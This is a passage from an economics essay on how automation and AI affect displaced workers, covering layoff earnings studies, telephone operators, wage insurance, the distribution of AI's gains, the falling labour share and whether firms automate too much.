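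Jacobson and colleagues give two other reasons why a long-held job can pay more than the next best one. Some employers pay above the market rate, because a union bargains for it or because better pay makes people work better. Others pay people less than their work is worth early in their careers and more later, so someone who loses the job halfway through misses the years of higher pay.

The Pennsylvania losses varied by industry in ways that fit these explanations. Five years on, former workers in primary metals, such as steel, earned 40% less than expected, while those in finance, insurance and real estate earned 3.5% less. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that skills in finance may transfer more easily between employers, or that the industry was growing fast enough to offer similar jobs. The finance group had only 183 people, so its figure is uncertain.

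Software engineers probably have more in common with the finance workers than with the steelworkers, since many companies use the same programming languages and tools. If one software company fails while others are hiring, its engineers may lose little. But when a program takes over a task, skill at that task loses value at every company that can buy the program, so changing employers no longer helps much.

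Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change explains 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss, which would be about 11 points of a 25% loss. When new jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills she lacks, she moves to a lower-paying occupation that can still use the skills she has. They measured how fast each occupation was changing from the skills that employers listed in nearly all online vacancies.

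Technical skills also lose value while people are still using them. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) describes how workers learn on the job while their existing skills become outdated. Experience adds less to pay in occupations that change quickly. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage that shrinks rapidly, and many move into slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, estimated that the return to applied science and engineering degrees falls by more than half in the first ten years of work.

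The rapid aging of programming skills makes the loss smaller in one way, because a developer of 40 whose pay had already stopped rising has fewer future raises to lose. It also makes another job at her old pay harder to find. While she was employed, she could learn new tools at work, and her employer valued her knowledge of its systems. When she applies elsewhere, she competes with people who learned the new tools more recently. Deming and Noray's vacancy data end in 2019, and AI has probably made programming skills age faster since then.

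The size of the loss also depends on how many similar jobs are open. In the fifth year after losing their jobs, manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania earned 17% less than expected if they had found work in the same narrow industry, but 38% less if they had left manufacturing altogether. The difference may be partly because the strongest candidates got the jobs in their old industry. But when AI reduces hiring across an occupation, even strong candidates compete for fewer jobs.

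### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Around 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving over half of the national network installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Smaller cities usually switched over all at once.

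Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. The number of young telephone operators in those 261 cities fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, who did most of this work.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced the existing operators through successive censuses, using family trees from a genealogy website because most women changed their surnames when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and compared both groups with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

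Ten years later, operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job than those elsewhere. The gap is modest because most young operators would have left by then anyway, often to marry. Operators aged 26 or over had been more likely to make a career of it, and they lost more. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all, so more than half of the women in this age group who lost their careers ended up without a paid job.

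Among operators of all ages who still worked, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures use the typical pay of each occupation in 1940, so they miss any loss of seniority pay. In a government survey of 78 former operators in two cities, published in 1933, after a year 18 had found other work with the telephone company, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 apparently had neither.

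Younger women who would have become operators did much better. Their employment rate changed by 0.03 percentage points after a switch, although the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. More of them took secretarial and typing jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross's best estimate is that almost none of the 0.66-point fall became unemployment, but the margin of error is too wide to firmly rule out that all of it did.

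Even so, the newcomers seem to have lost some income. The average pay of the occupations in which young women worked fell by about 1%. Only about 1.5% of working young women had lost the chance to be operators, so if they bore the whole fall, they ended up in occupations that paid roughly half as much. The estimate is imprecise, and the true average fall could be close to zero or twice as large.

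Feigenbaum and Gross examined why employment held up. Telephone calls did not get cheaper, since companies typically raised their rates when they switched to dialling. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The elasticity rule therefore can't explain the new jobs. The best explanation is that employers found new uses for the women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for example, began to hire stenographers. This reinstatement effect was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

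Judged by employment rates alone, these cities absorbed the switch to dial telephones, one of the largest automation projects in history, within a few years. But the new jobs went mostly to women who had not been operators, and many of the older operators never recovered. Software engineers could have a harder time finding other work, since AI is changing many office jobs at once, while the dial telephone did not affect the work of typists or waitresses.

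### Dutch firms that automated

The telephone case is extreme because the machines took over almost the whole job. Automation is usually more limited. A study of the Netherlands measured its effects on workers in all private industries except finance. According to Gizmodo's *The Trickle-Down Disaster of Automation*, the data covered 36,490 companies and around 5 million workers.

Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2025), Bessen, Goos and colleagues used bursts between 2000 and 2016 to compare how workers' earnings changed at firms that were automating and firms that were not. Over five years, workers already at the automating firms lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings. Older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms lost more.

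The Dutch average loss of 9% of a year's pay is much smaller than the 1.4 to 2.8 years of pay in the American layoff study, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The Dutch average covers five years instead of twenty and includes everyone at the firm, whether or not they left. An average of 9% could mean that one worker in ten lost 90% of a year's pay and the other nine lost nothing. The Dutch losses came from working fewer days, not from lower wage rates, while most of the Pennsylvania losses came from worse-paid jobs.

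*Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation displaces far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually, but that the country's benefits replaced only part of the lost wages. In a related paper, *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), they found that automating firms grew faster than others in both revenue and employment, but that their job growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. A firm can therefore add jobs over a decade while some of its original employees end up worse off.

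Spending on computers caused no such losses. This finding is mildly encouraging for software engineers, because an AI assistant that helps a person write code is more like an office computer than a machine that packs boxes. It is less reassuring about coding agents that finish whole tasks, and the Dutch data end six years before ChatGPT came out.

### What earnings records leave out

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the records of male workers in Pennsylvania to deaths across the United States from 1980 to 2006, and found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs died at higher rates. Davis and von Wachter list other consequences, including worse health and lower educational achievement among the workers' children. Software engineers may be better protected than Pennsylvania's factory workers because they earn more and can save more, but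 the studies don't show how much that helps.

Fear of losing a job also harms people who never lose one. Davis and von Wachter found in survey data that workers' anxiety about their jobs and pay closely follows actual labour market conditions and rises quickly when the economy worsens. Earnings records don't capture this anxiety or the losses of community and self-respect that DeMartino listed.

Losing a small number of jobs can affect many newcomers. Young women moved in and out of telephone operating so quickly that removing 2% of jobs may have closed an entry route for 10% to 15% of an age group.

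Recessions are the nearest modern comparison. People who enter the labour market during one tend to earn less for years afterwards, perhaps because employers hiring for skilled jobs raise their requirements when they have many applicants. The total loss depends heavily on how long the pay gap lasts. Suppose a graduate takes a $60,000 job because the $80,000 one no longer exists. At a discount rate of 5%, she loses about $360,000 over a 40-year career if the gap never closes, but about $96,000 if it closes evenly over ten years. Many people catch up after a recession because hiring recovers. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior posts, evidence from recessions will understate what newcomers lose.

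### Retraining and wage insurance

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and gave people extended unemployment benefits while they trained. It also covered people whose employers had moved production abroad, so in principle an engineer could have got help if her job moved to India, but not if it was automated. Between 2009 and 2022, TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each.

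People who retrain need money to live on while they study, and they must guess which occupations will be hiring when they finish. Someone who left a factory in 2021 to learn programming may have guessed wrong. Older workers also have fewer years to use what they learn, and *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) cites a review of many programmes that found weaker results for them.

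TAA therefore offered workers aged 50 and over an alternative called wage insurance. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government paid half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 got $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and workers whose new job paid more than $50,000 were ineligible.

Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 workers to estimate the effect of wage insurance, which Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offers from age 50. They compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those who were just under. The age limit made this almost a natural experiment, but Americans can also get disability benefits more easily from 50, which leads some to stop working. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied for TAA unsuccessfully. Two years after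 the job loss, the older workers in this group were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be working than the younger ones. Among workers who qualified for TAA, the older ones were 8.8 points more likely to be working. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

Wage insurance raised employment among eligible workers by between 8 and 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had faded to nothing after four. Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in four years than workers just too young for the scheme, who earned $68,630, mostly because they went back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs, but also none that they moved into growing industries, as supporters of wage insurance had hoped. The extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits were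 worth more than the payments, so the scheme saved the government money.

That is an impressive result, but workers still lost a lot of income. Those in the study had previously earned about $45,000 a year, or $180,000 over four years at that rate. They earned about 38% of that without wage insurance and about 48% with it.

Other schemes have done less. In Canada, a trial that paid 75% of the difference between people's old and new pay for two years had modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many couldn't. American experiments with cash bonuses for finding a job quickly paid about a tenth as much as wage insurance and had much smaller effects on employment. But wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on earnings and employment, according to Virginia data in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and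 colleagues, 2021).

A software developer earning $148,100 would have received nothing from the scheme as it existed unless she had taken a job paying $50,000 or less. After a 25% pay cut, she would still earn about $111,000. The table shows what more generous versions would pay her if she immediately started a new job at $111,000, and compares those payments with the average loss in a good and a bad labour market.

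| Support | Value to her | Share of a $207,000 loss | Share of a $415,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TAA spending per worker | $27,000 | 13% | 7% |
| Wage insurance, $10,000 cap, no limit on new pay | $10,000 | 5% | 2% |
| Wage insurance, no cap and no limit | $37,000 | 18% | 9% |
| The same, plus an earnings gain like that of TAA workers | $96,000 | 46% | 23% |

The last row is optimistic. It assumes that she gains 10% of her old pay for four years, as the TAA workers did. But they gained mainly by being out of work for less time, and many engineers would have found a job quickly without help. It also assumes that a much bigger scheme would work as well. Fewer than 0.3% of people who claimed unemployment benefits could get wage insurance under TAA. If thousands of engineers were eligible at once and all searched harder for the same few vacancies, some would only be taking jobs that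 others would have got.

None of these programmes comes close to fully compensating someone on a software engineer's pay. The program in the example passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, so its gains could cover the losses. But even wage insurance without a cap covers only half of the pay gap for two years, and the gap can last for decades. To replace the lost earnings, a scheme would have to pay the whole difference for as long as it lasted, and people would then have little financial reason to look for a better-paid job.

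No version of wage insurance would help graduates who never got hired, because it pays a share of the difference between a former wage and a new one, and they have no former wage. They could retrain in theory, but many have just spent four years and a lot of money training for a job they can't get.

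## Who receives the gains?

With logarithmic weights, the program that replaced the ten specialists was a net benefit only if about a quarter of its saving reached ordinary customers. Such a saving can go to four groups. Buyers may get lower prices, better products or new ones. The firm may keep the money as profit, or its remaining staff may get higher pay. The companies that supply the AI, or the computers it runs on, may charge enough to take much of the saving.

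### Lower prices and free products

In a market with many similar sellers, competition pushes the price down to cost, so buyers get the whole saving. If each $1 increase in price loses the same number of customers, a monopolist whose cost per customer falls by $10 does best by cutting its price by $5. In the simplest model of n equal competitors that each decide how much to sell, buyers get n/(n + 1) of the saving, which is 75% for three firms and 90% for nine. This assumes that all the firms have the new tool. If only one does, its rivals' costs still largely set the price, and it can keep most of the saving.

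These rules fit software badly because most of the cost is in writing it, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Suppose a company sells scheduling software to 10,000 clinics for $100 a year each and spends $600,000 of that $1 million on developers. AI tools then cut its spending on developers to $400,000. Serving one more clinic still costs almost nothing, so the most profitable price is still $100, and the company keeps the whole $200,000. The clinics gain only if the company spends some of the money on a better product, or if cheaper development attracts a competitor. Even if a competitor appears, a clinic with ten years of records in the old system may not switch. Custom software should work differently, because contractors bid against each other and developers' pay makes up most of the bid.

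Software has become cheaper even where competition was weak. Jaison Abel, Ernst Berndt and Alan White (2003) compared equivalent products and estimated that the prices of Microsoft's personal computer software fell by about 4% a year from 1993 to 2001, or nearly 30% in total. US courts found that Microsoft was illegally protecting a monopoly in operating systems for part of that time.

Much software is free, so its benefits don't appear in prices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. These answers measure the consumer surplus from having a service instead of going without it, which is much larger than the gain from producing it more cheaply, because search engines would still exist if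 they took twice as many engineers to build.

AI fits this pattern so far. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American users a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024, while its main suppliers earned about $7 billion from it in the US. The surplus estimate depends on people's guesses about how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for a month. The suppliers were also spending heavily to win users, and they may charge more once they need to make a profit.

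### What innovators keep

William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in the American economy kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% at first, and that these profits then shrink by about 20% a year as others copy the idea or find a better one.

Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth $100/0.10 = $1,000 today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth $7/(0.10 + 0.20), or about $23. This is 2.3% of the total, close to Nordhaus's figure.

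The same calculation applies to the firm in the example. If it kept all of its $700,000 at first and competition eroded the profit by 20% a year, it would keep a third of the long-run value and its customers would get two-thirds. That is well above the roughly one-quarter customers need to get for the program to be a net benefit. If competition eroded the profit by only 3% a year, customers would get about 23%, which is slightly too little.

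Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over the whole economy and half a century, so the share could be quite different in a market with a few AI suppliers. If the suppliers captured 30% of the value at first and lost only 5% of that profit a year, they would keep 20% of the total. This could happen if only two or three companies could afford to train the best models, or if customers built their work around one model and found it hard to switch. Chipmakers may be in an even stronger position, because Nvidia has few serious competitors.

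The cost of AI, however, has been falling very fast. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Spending rose about 2.4-fold a year and output about 21-fold, so the computing cost per unit of output fell by almost 90% a year. A supplier that didn't improve its models would soon have been unable to charge its old price. This suggests that profits on any one model erode much faster than 20% a year, though the companies that keep releasing the best model could stay very profitable.

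### Pay for those who keep their jobs

Employers share gains with their staff when they would struggle to replace them, which depends on how scarce the remaining skills are and how easily staff can find another job. Researchers have looked for AI's effect on pay in several kinds of data. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) reports advertised pay from Indeed Hiring Lab. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) uses average weekly pay, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's payroll records. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) studies starting pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, studies average pay by occupation.

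| Source | Pay measured | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duprey | Advertised, in the most AI-exposed occupations | 2026 | +46% since 2021, against +25% in the least exposed |
| Davis | Average weekly, in computer systems design | By February 2026 | +16.7% since autumn 2022, against +7.5% nationally |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay of full-time staff | June 2026 | No clear effect |
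| Azar and colleagues | Starting pay at exposed firms, after inflation | 2025 | 4.5% lower relative to the least exposed firms |
| Edlich and Slok | Average in highly exposed occupations, after inflation | 2025 | 6.7% lower relative to other occupations |

The first two results look better for workers than they are, because average pay rises when a company stops hiring beginners. Suppose a firm has four juniors on $80,000 and six seniors on $160,000, so the average is $128,000. If the firm loses two juniors and doesn't replace them, the average rises 9% to $140,000 without anyone getting a raise. Duprey reports, using Indeed's data, that 29% of vacancies in the most exposed occupations were entry-level and 22% were senior in 2021. By 2026, 10% were entry-level and 47% were senior. Since ChatGPT came out, exposed jobs have gained an advertised pay premium of about 5.7%, but this shrinks to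 2.4% when Indeed's economists account for seniority.

The industry Davis studied lost 5% of its jobs over the same period, which probably had a similar effect on its average pay. His national figure of 7.5% is also lower than the 13% rise in average pay across all occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 in the official employer survey. He found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations.

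The Apollo estimate is large but provides little information about software engineers. It compares the level of real pay before and after 2023, so 6.7% is the average gap since then, not a yearly slowdown. The loss was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, and Edlich and Slok found no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter, which includes software developers. They matched only 321 of about 800 occupations and acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected the result.

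They also conclude that companies are gaining from AI through lower pay, not job cuts. But their estimate of the effect on employment is compatible with anything from a 21% fall to an 11% rise, so they can't rule out that companies also cut jobs.

Azar and colleagues estimate that starting pay at exposed firms fell 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level staff, relative to the least exposed firms, while senior pay was stable or rose. They used career histories from online profiles covering 138 million workers. The pay data come partly from job advertisements, visa applications and pay-sharing websites, and a statistical model estimates the rest. If the model relies on typical pay for a job title, a change in the titles that firms use could look like a pay cut. The ADP result deserves more weight because payroll records show what employers pay, although base pay leaves out bonuses and shares.

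These sources agree more on seniority. Advertised pay for senior jobs in exposed occupations rose 45% from 2021, compared with 28% for other senior jobs. Davis found that more exposed occupations had slightly faster wage growth if experienced people in them earn much more than beginners, and slower growth if they earn about the same. A typical difference in exposure was associated with a difference in wage growth of at most 0.3 percentage points, while average wage growth was about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend. This fits Autor and Thompson's prediction that automating simple tasks raises the value of expertise, but so far the effect on pay is small.

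*Microsoft Says AI Has Boosted Worker Productivity*, an article in the competition policy journal The Sling, argues that pay has lagged productivity because employers have the power to set wages. Median pay for computer programmers fell 5.9% after inflation between 2022 and 2024, and pay for software engineers at the largest technology companies fell 2.2%, although managers gained 2.6%. The article says that in a competitive labour market, a productive worker could take a better offer elsewhere, so pay would keep up with productivity.

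Weak bargaining power probably contributes to stagnant pay, since companies hire far fewer engineers than in 2022, so fewer engineers can threaten to leave. But pay can stagnate in a competitive market too. If every developer writes 26% more code and customers don't want 26% more software, the extra code is worth less, and so is an extra developer. Pay in 2022 was also at the peak of a boom.

Changing jobs may be the main way to get paid for AI skills. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* reports a 2026 Indeed survey in which most employers said they paid new hires more for these skills, while over half of employees in AI-exposed roles said their earnings had stagnated or fallen in the past year. Advertised pay grew 2.9% for salaried jobs in the year to early 2026 but only 1.7% for hourly ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and HR Dive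 reports that advertised pay for hourly software jobs fell.

### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) argues that workers' pay depends on their role in relation to AI, not on skill. Its model has three groups. Builders, such as machine learning engineers and system architects, are needed to make AI and are also useful elsewhere. Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can do, including routine coding and translation, although some can also help make AI. Everyone else, such as doctors and teachers, does work that AI makes more productive but can't take over.

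Employers outside the AI industry can use either a replaceable worker or a unit of AI, so the worker can't earn more than the AI costs. As AI gets cheaper, her pay falls. Builders' pay rises because the AI industry competes for them with every other employer. If both groups earn the same when AI first becomes worth using, the gap between them grows like this:

builders' pay / replaceable workers' pay = (A/A*)^(1/α)

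Here A is the productivity of AI, A* is the level at which firms begin to use it, and α is the builders' share of the cost of making AI. The number of workers in each group doesn't appear in the formula, so training more builders would not narrow the gap.

The table applies the model to an invented economy of 30 replaceable workers, 20 builders and 50 others, in which everyone earns the same before AI. Builders account for half the cost of making AI (α = 0.5). The last column gives the tax on builders' pay that would return replaceable workers to their pay before AI.

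| AI productivity (A/A*) | Total output | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Others' pay | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1% | −14% | +23% | +1% | 17% |
| 1.5 | +4% | −31% | +56% | +4% | 29% |
| 1.87 | +10% | −45% | +93% | +10% | 35% |
| 4 | +38% | −31% | +142% | +38% | 19% |

When AI is 1.87 times as productive as at the start, the last replaceable workers leave their old jobs for the AI industry. From then on, everyone's pay grows in line with output, so the tax can fall. The builders are better off than before AI in every row, even after paying the tax. Replaceable workers fare worst during the transition, and the early gains in output are tiny compared with the income that shifts between groups. In the first row, output is 1% higher, but replaceable workers have lost 14% of their pay.

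The model leaves out much of what displaced people lose, because it assumes that replaceable workers move to new jobs at once and never go a year without pay. It also assumes that only labour produces AI, so under competition all income goes to workers and none to investors. Jackson and Kanik also consider a monopoly AI supplier, which charges more and sells less than competing suppliers would. As a result, AI spreads more slowly, replaceable workers lose less, builders gain less, and output is lower. The monopolist's profit is too small at first to compensate the replaceable workers but eventually becomes large enough.

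### The labour share in 2026

The labour share is the part of national income paid to employees. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income (all the income that production generates) in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a labour share below half since records began in 1929. According to Fortune (2026), the share was 51.4% a year earlier and 58% in 1980, and corporate profits rose from 6% to nearly 12% of income over the 45 years from 1980.

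Another official measure of workers' share of income covers only businesses outside farming. That share fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

Wages can rise while the labour share falls, as long as other income grows faster. If national income grows 6% and total pay grows 4%, a labour share of 50% falls to 49.1%, even though workers earn more in total. The share fell from 51.4% to 49.6% over the year, so total pay in dollars rose if national income grew by more than 3.6%. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* reports that wages and salaries grew about 4%, from $12.88 trillion to $13.39 trillion a year.

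But prices and the number of workers also rise, so each worker gains less than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay and benefits grew only 0.3% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and GDN Online reports that real weekly earnings hardly changed in the first half of 2026. The labour share fell while the typical worker's pay was nearly flat.

AI can't have caused most of the decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who says the fall began in 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad among the causes. AI might have contributed more to the past year's fall, by raising the profits of companies that sell or use it, but the national figures can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

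In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, the think tank ITIF argues that much of the income not going to workers isn't profit. The national accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. This rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68%. The point is correct but explains little of the decline in workers' share. Rental income is only around 3% of national income, and if it had grown at the same rate as wages, its share would be less than half a percentage point lower. Corporate profits are much larger and reached a record share in the third quarter of 2026.

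### Engels' pause

British workers had a much longer period of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% compared with 90%.

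Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machines made investment very profitable, so a larger share of national income went to factory owners. They saved much of their profits and built more factories. Once there was enough capital for the growing workforce, additional investment raised wages instead of profits.

Other historians dispute both the size of the pause and its cause. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would mean there was no pause after 1820. Charles Feinstein (1998) used better price data and found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Wages grow faster under Gregory Clark's later price index than under Feinstein's. Machines were also not the only thing holding down wages. Britain was at war with France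 for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, its population was growing fast, and the Corn Laws kept bread expensive until 1846.

If Allen is right, automation did eventually benefit workers in the 19th century, but too late for someone who started work in 1790 and died in 1840. Large investment in data centres might lead to a similar pause in wage growth, with AI suppliers' profits paying for more computers. In Wabenga Yango's model, better AI also raises the return on capital, especially on AI itself. Wages rise too, unless AI can replace workers much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates mostly describe older machines, though, and may not apply to coding agents. Allen's account also depends on the new factories needing workers. Data centres need few people, so wages might not catch up in the same way.

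### Developers in other countries

The gains from automating software work often go to one country and the losses to another. Suppose an American bank pays an Indian company $5 million a year for the work of 100 developers. With AI tools that cost $200,000, 60 developers can do the same work, and the price falls to $3.2 million. The bank saves $1.8 million, and the American AI supplier earns $200,000. India earns $2 million a year less from abroad, and 40 developers need other work. The world as a whole gains whatever those 40 people go on to produce, minus the cost of running the AI, but the United States gains even if they find no other work.

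The United States could in theory tax its winners to compensate its losers, but no government can tax an American bank to compensate a developer in Bengaluru. Compensation is therefore even less likely across borders than within a country. The weights given to different people's gains and losses also matter more internationally. With logarithmic utility, a dollar lost by a developer who earns $10,000 a year counts six times as much as a dollar saved by a customer who earns $60,000.

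Outsourcing companies may still gain from AI. Cheaper software could bring them more orders, and AI tools can help a good developer in a low-wage country do work that clients used to keep at home. Early evidence from India is mixed. IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026) reports that Indian employers advertise substantial premiums for AI skills, while 54% of workers say their pay has stagnated or fallen. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch, not AI.

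Consumers in poorer countries share in the gains when a product is free or cheap everywhere. A student in Lagos can use the same free AI system as one in London. But a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.4% of a $60,000 income and 8% of a $3,000 income, so the most capable tools reach fewer people in poorer countries.

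## Can competing firms automate too much?

Economists usually assume that a firm automates a task only when this saves resources. If a program costs less than the people who did the work, the firm can make the same product with less of the economy's labour and materials, freeing the rest for other uses. Competition should make this assumption safer, since wasteful firms lose customers to more efficient ones.

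A firm deciding whether to automate compares the price of a program with the wages of the workers it would replace, but employing them means society gives up what they would produce elsewhere. The wage equals the value of that output if workers can move at once to other jobs with the same pay. If they can't, a firm may cut its own costs by automating and still leave society poorer.

### Pay above the next best job

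The firm with ten specialists pays them $800,000 a year, so it would buy the program at any price below that. In other jobs, the specialists would produce $600,000 a year. Suppose the program cost $700,000 a year to build and run instead of $100,000. The firm would still buy it and save $100,000 a year. But society would be spending $700,000 a year to free people who would produce $600,000 a year elsewhere, so it would be $100,000 a year poorer even after all ten had found new jobs.

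Economists use the word rent for the extra $20,000 a year that each specialist earned over her next best job. When the firm stops paying this rent, it gains what the specialist loses, so that part of its saving is only a transfer from her. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation targets tasks with high rents because firms save the most there. They estimate that the waste from this targeting offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They also attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents.

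Even on these estimates, automation produced a net gain, equal to 10–40% of the potential gain. The estimates also depend on dividing pay into rents and rewards for scarce skill, and payroll records don't separate the two.

In principle, the firm and the specialists could avoid the waste by bargaining. If the program costs $700,000, each specialist would be better off staying for $65,000 than leaving for $60,000, and the firm would rather pay them $650,000 in total than buy the program. But employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, and a firm that tried might lose its best people first.

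AI may not stay long in the price range where this waste occurs. The computing cost of a unit of AI output has been falling by almost 90% a year. At that pace, a program that costs $800,000 a year would cost less than $600,000 about six weeks later, and replacing the specialists would then save real resources. But the cost of having people check the program's work falls much more slowly, and it may make up most of the total.

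### Small savings and taxes on labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but hardly raises productivity. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* illustrates their argument with self-checkout machines in grocery shops, which do not make the remaining staff more productive. Suppose a machine costs $29,000 a year and replaces a cashier who cost $30,000. If she starts another $30,000 job the next day, society gains $1,000 a year. If she is out of work for a month first, she loses $2,500 in wages, which takes two and a half years of savings to offset.

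So-so automation is therefore not wasteful in itself, but its small productivity gains leave little to offset any other harm. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument leaves out what the cashiers go on to produce. According to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo hold that automation since the 1980s has worsened inequality, held down wages and hurt productivity.

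Taxes can lead a firm to automate even when doing so saves little. Brown, in an article for MIT's business school, reports that the United States has taxed labour at about 25% on average in recent decades, while the rate on capital such as equipment and software fell to about 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the effective tax on labour above 28.5%. Part of the gap between labour and capital rates comes from rules that let businesses write off an investment immediately instead of over its useful life.

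Suppose a firm pays $100 for a person's work. She gets $75 and the government gets $25 in tax. A machine could do the work for $80 plus a 5% tax, or $84, so the firm automates and saves $16. If the worker then gives up paid work, society has spent $80 to free time that she was willing to sell for $75, a loss of at least $5. If she moves to another job where her work is also worth $100, society gains $20. So the tax argument, like the others, depends on what displaced workers do next.

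In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. If that is politically impossible, smaller reforms could raise employment by 1.14–1.96%, and Acemoglu and colleagues would then add a tax on automation. ITIF (2020) rejects a similar proposal from MIT's Work of the Future project, disputing the project's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery and arguing that higher taxes on machines would significantly lower wage growth.

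The tax bias towards automating software engineers' work is modest. An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on a developer's salary of $148,100, or about $11,300 a year, but none on an AI subscription. That difference could change the employer's choice if AI cost almost as much as the developer, but not if it cost a tenth as much.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation in the difficulty displaced workers have borrowing. These workers lose income at first and recover part of it as they retrain or find other work. They would like to borrow against their later earnings, but lenders are reluctant to lend to people without a job. This reason doesn't rely on taxes or on a preference for equality.

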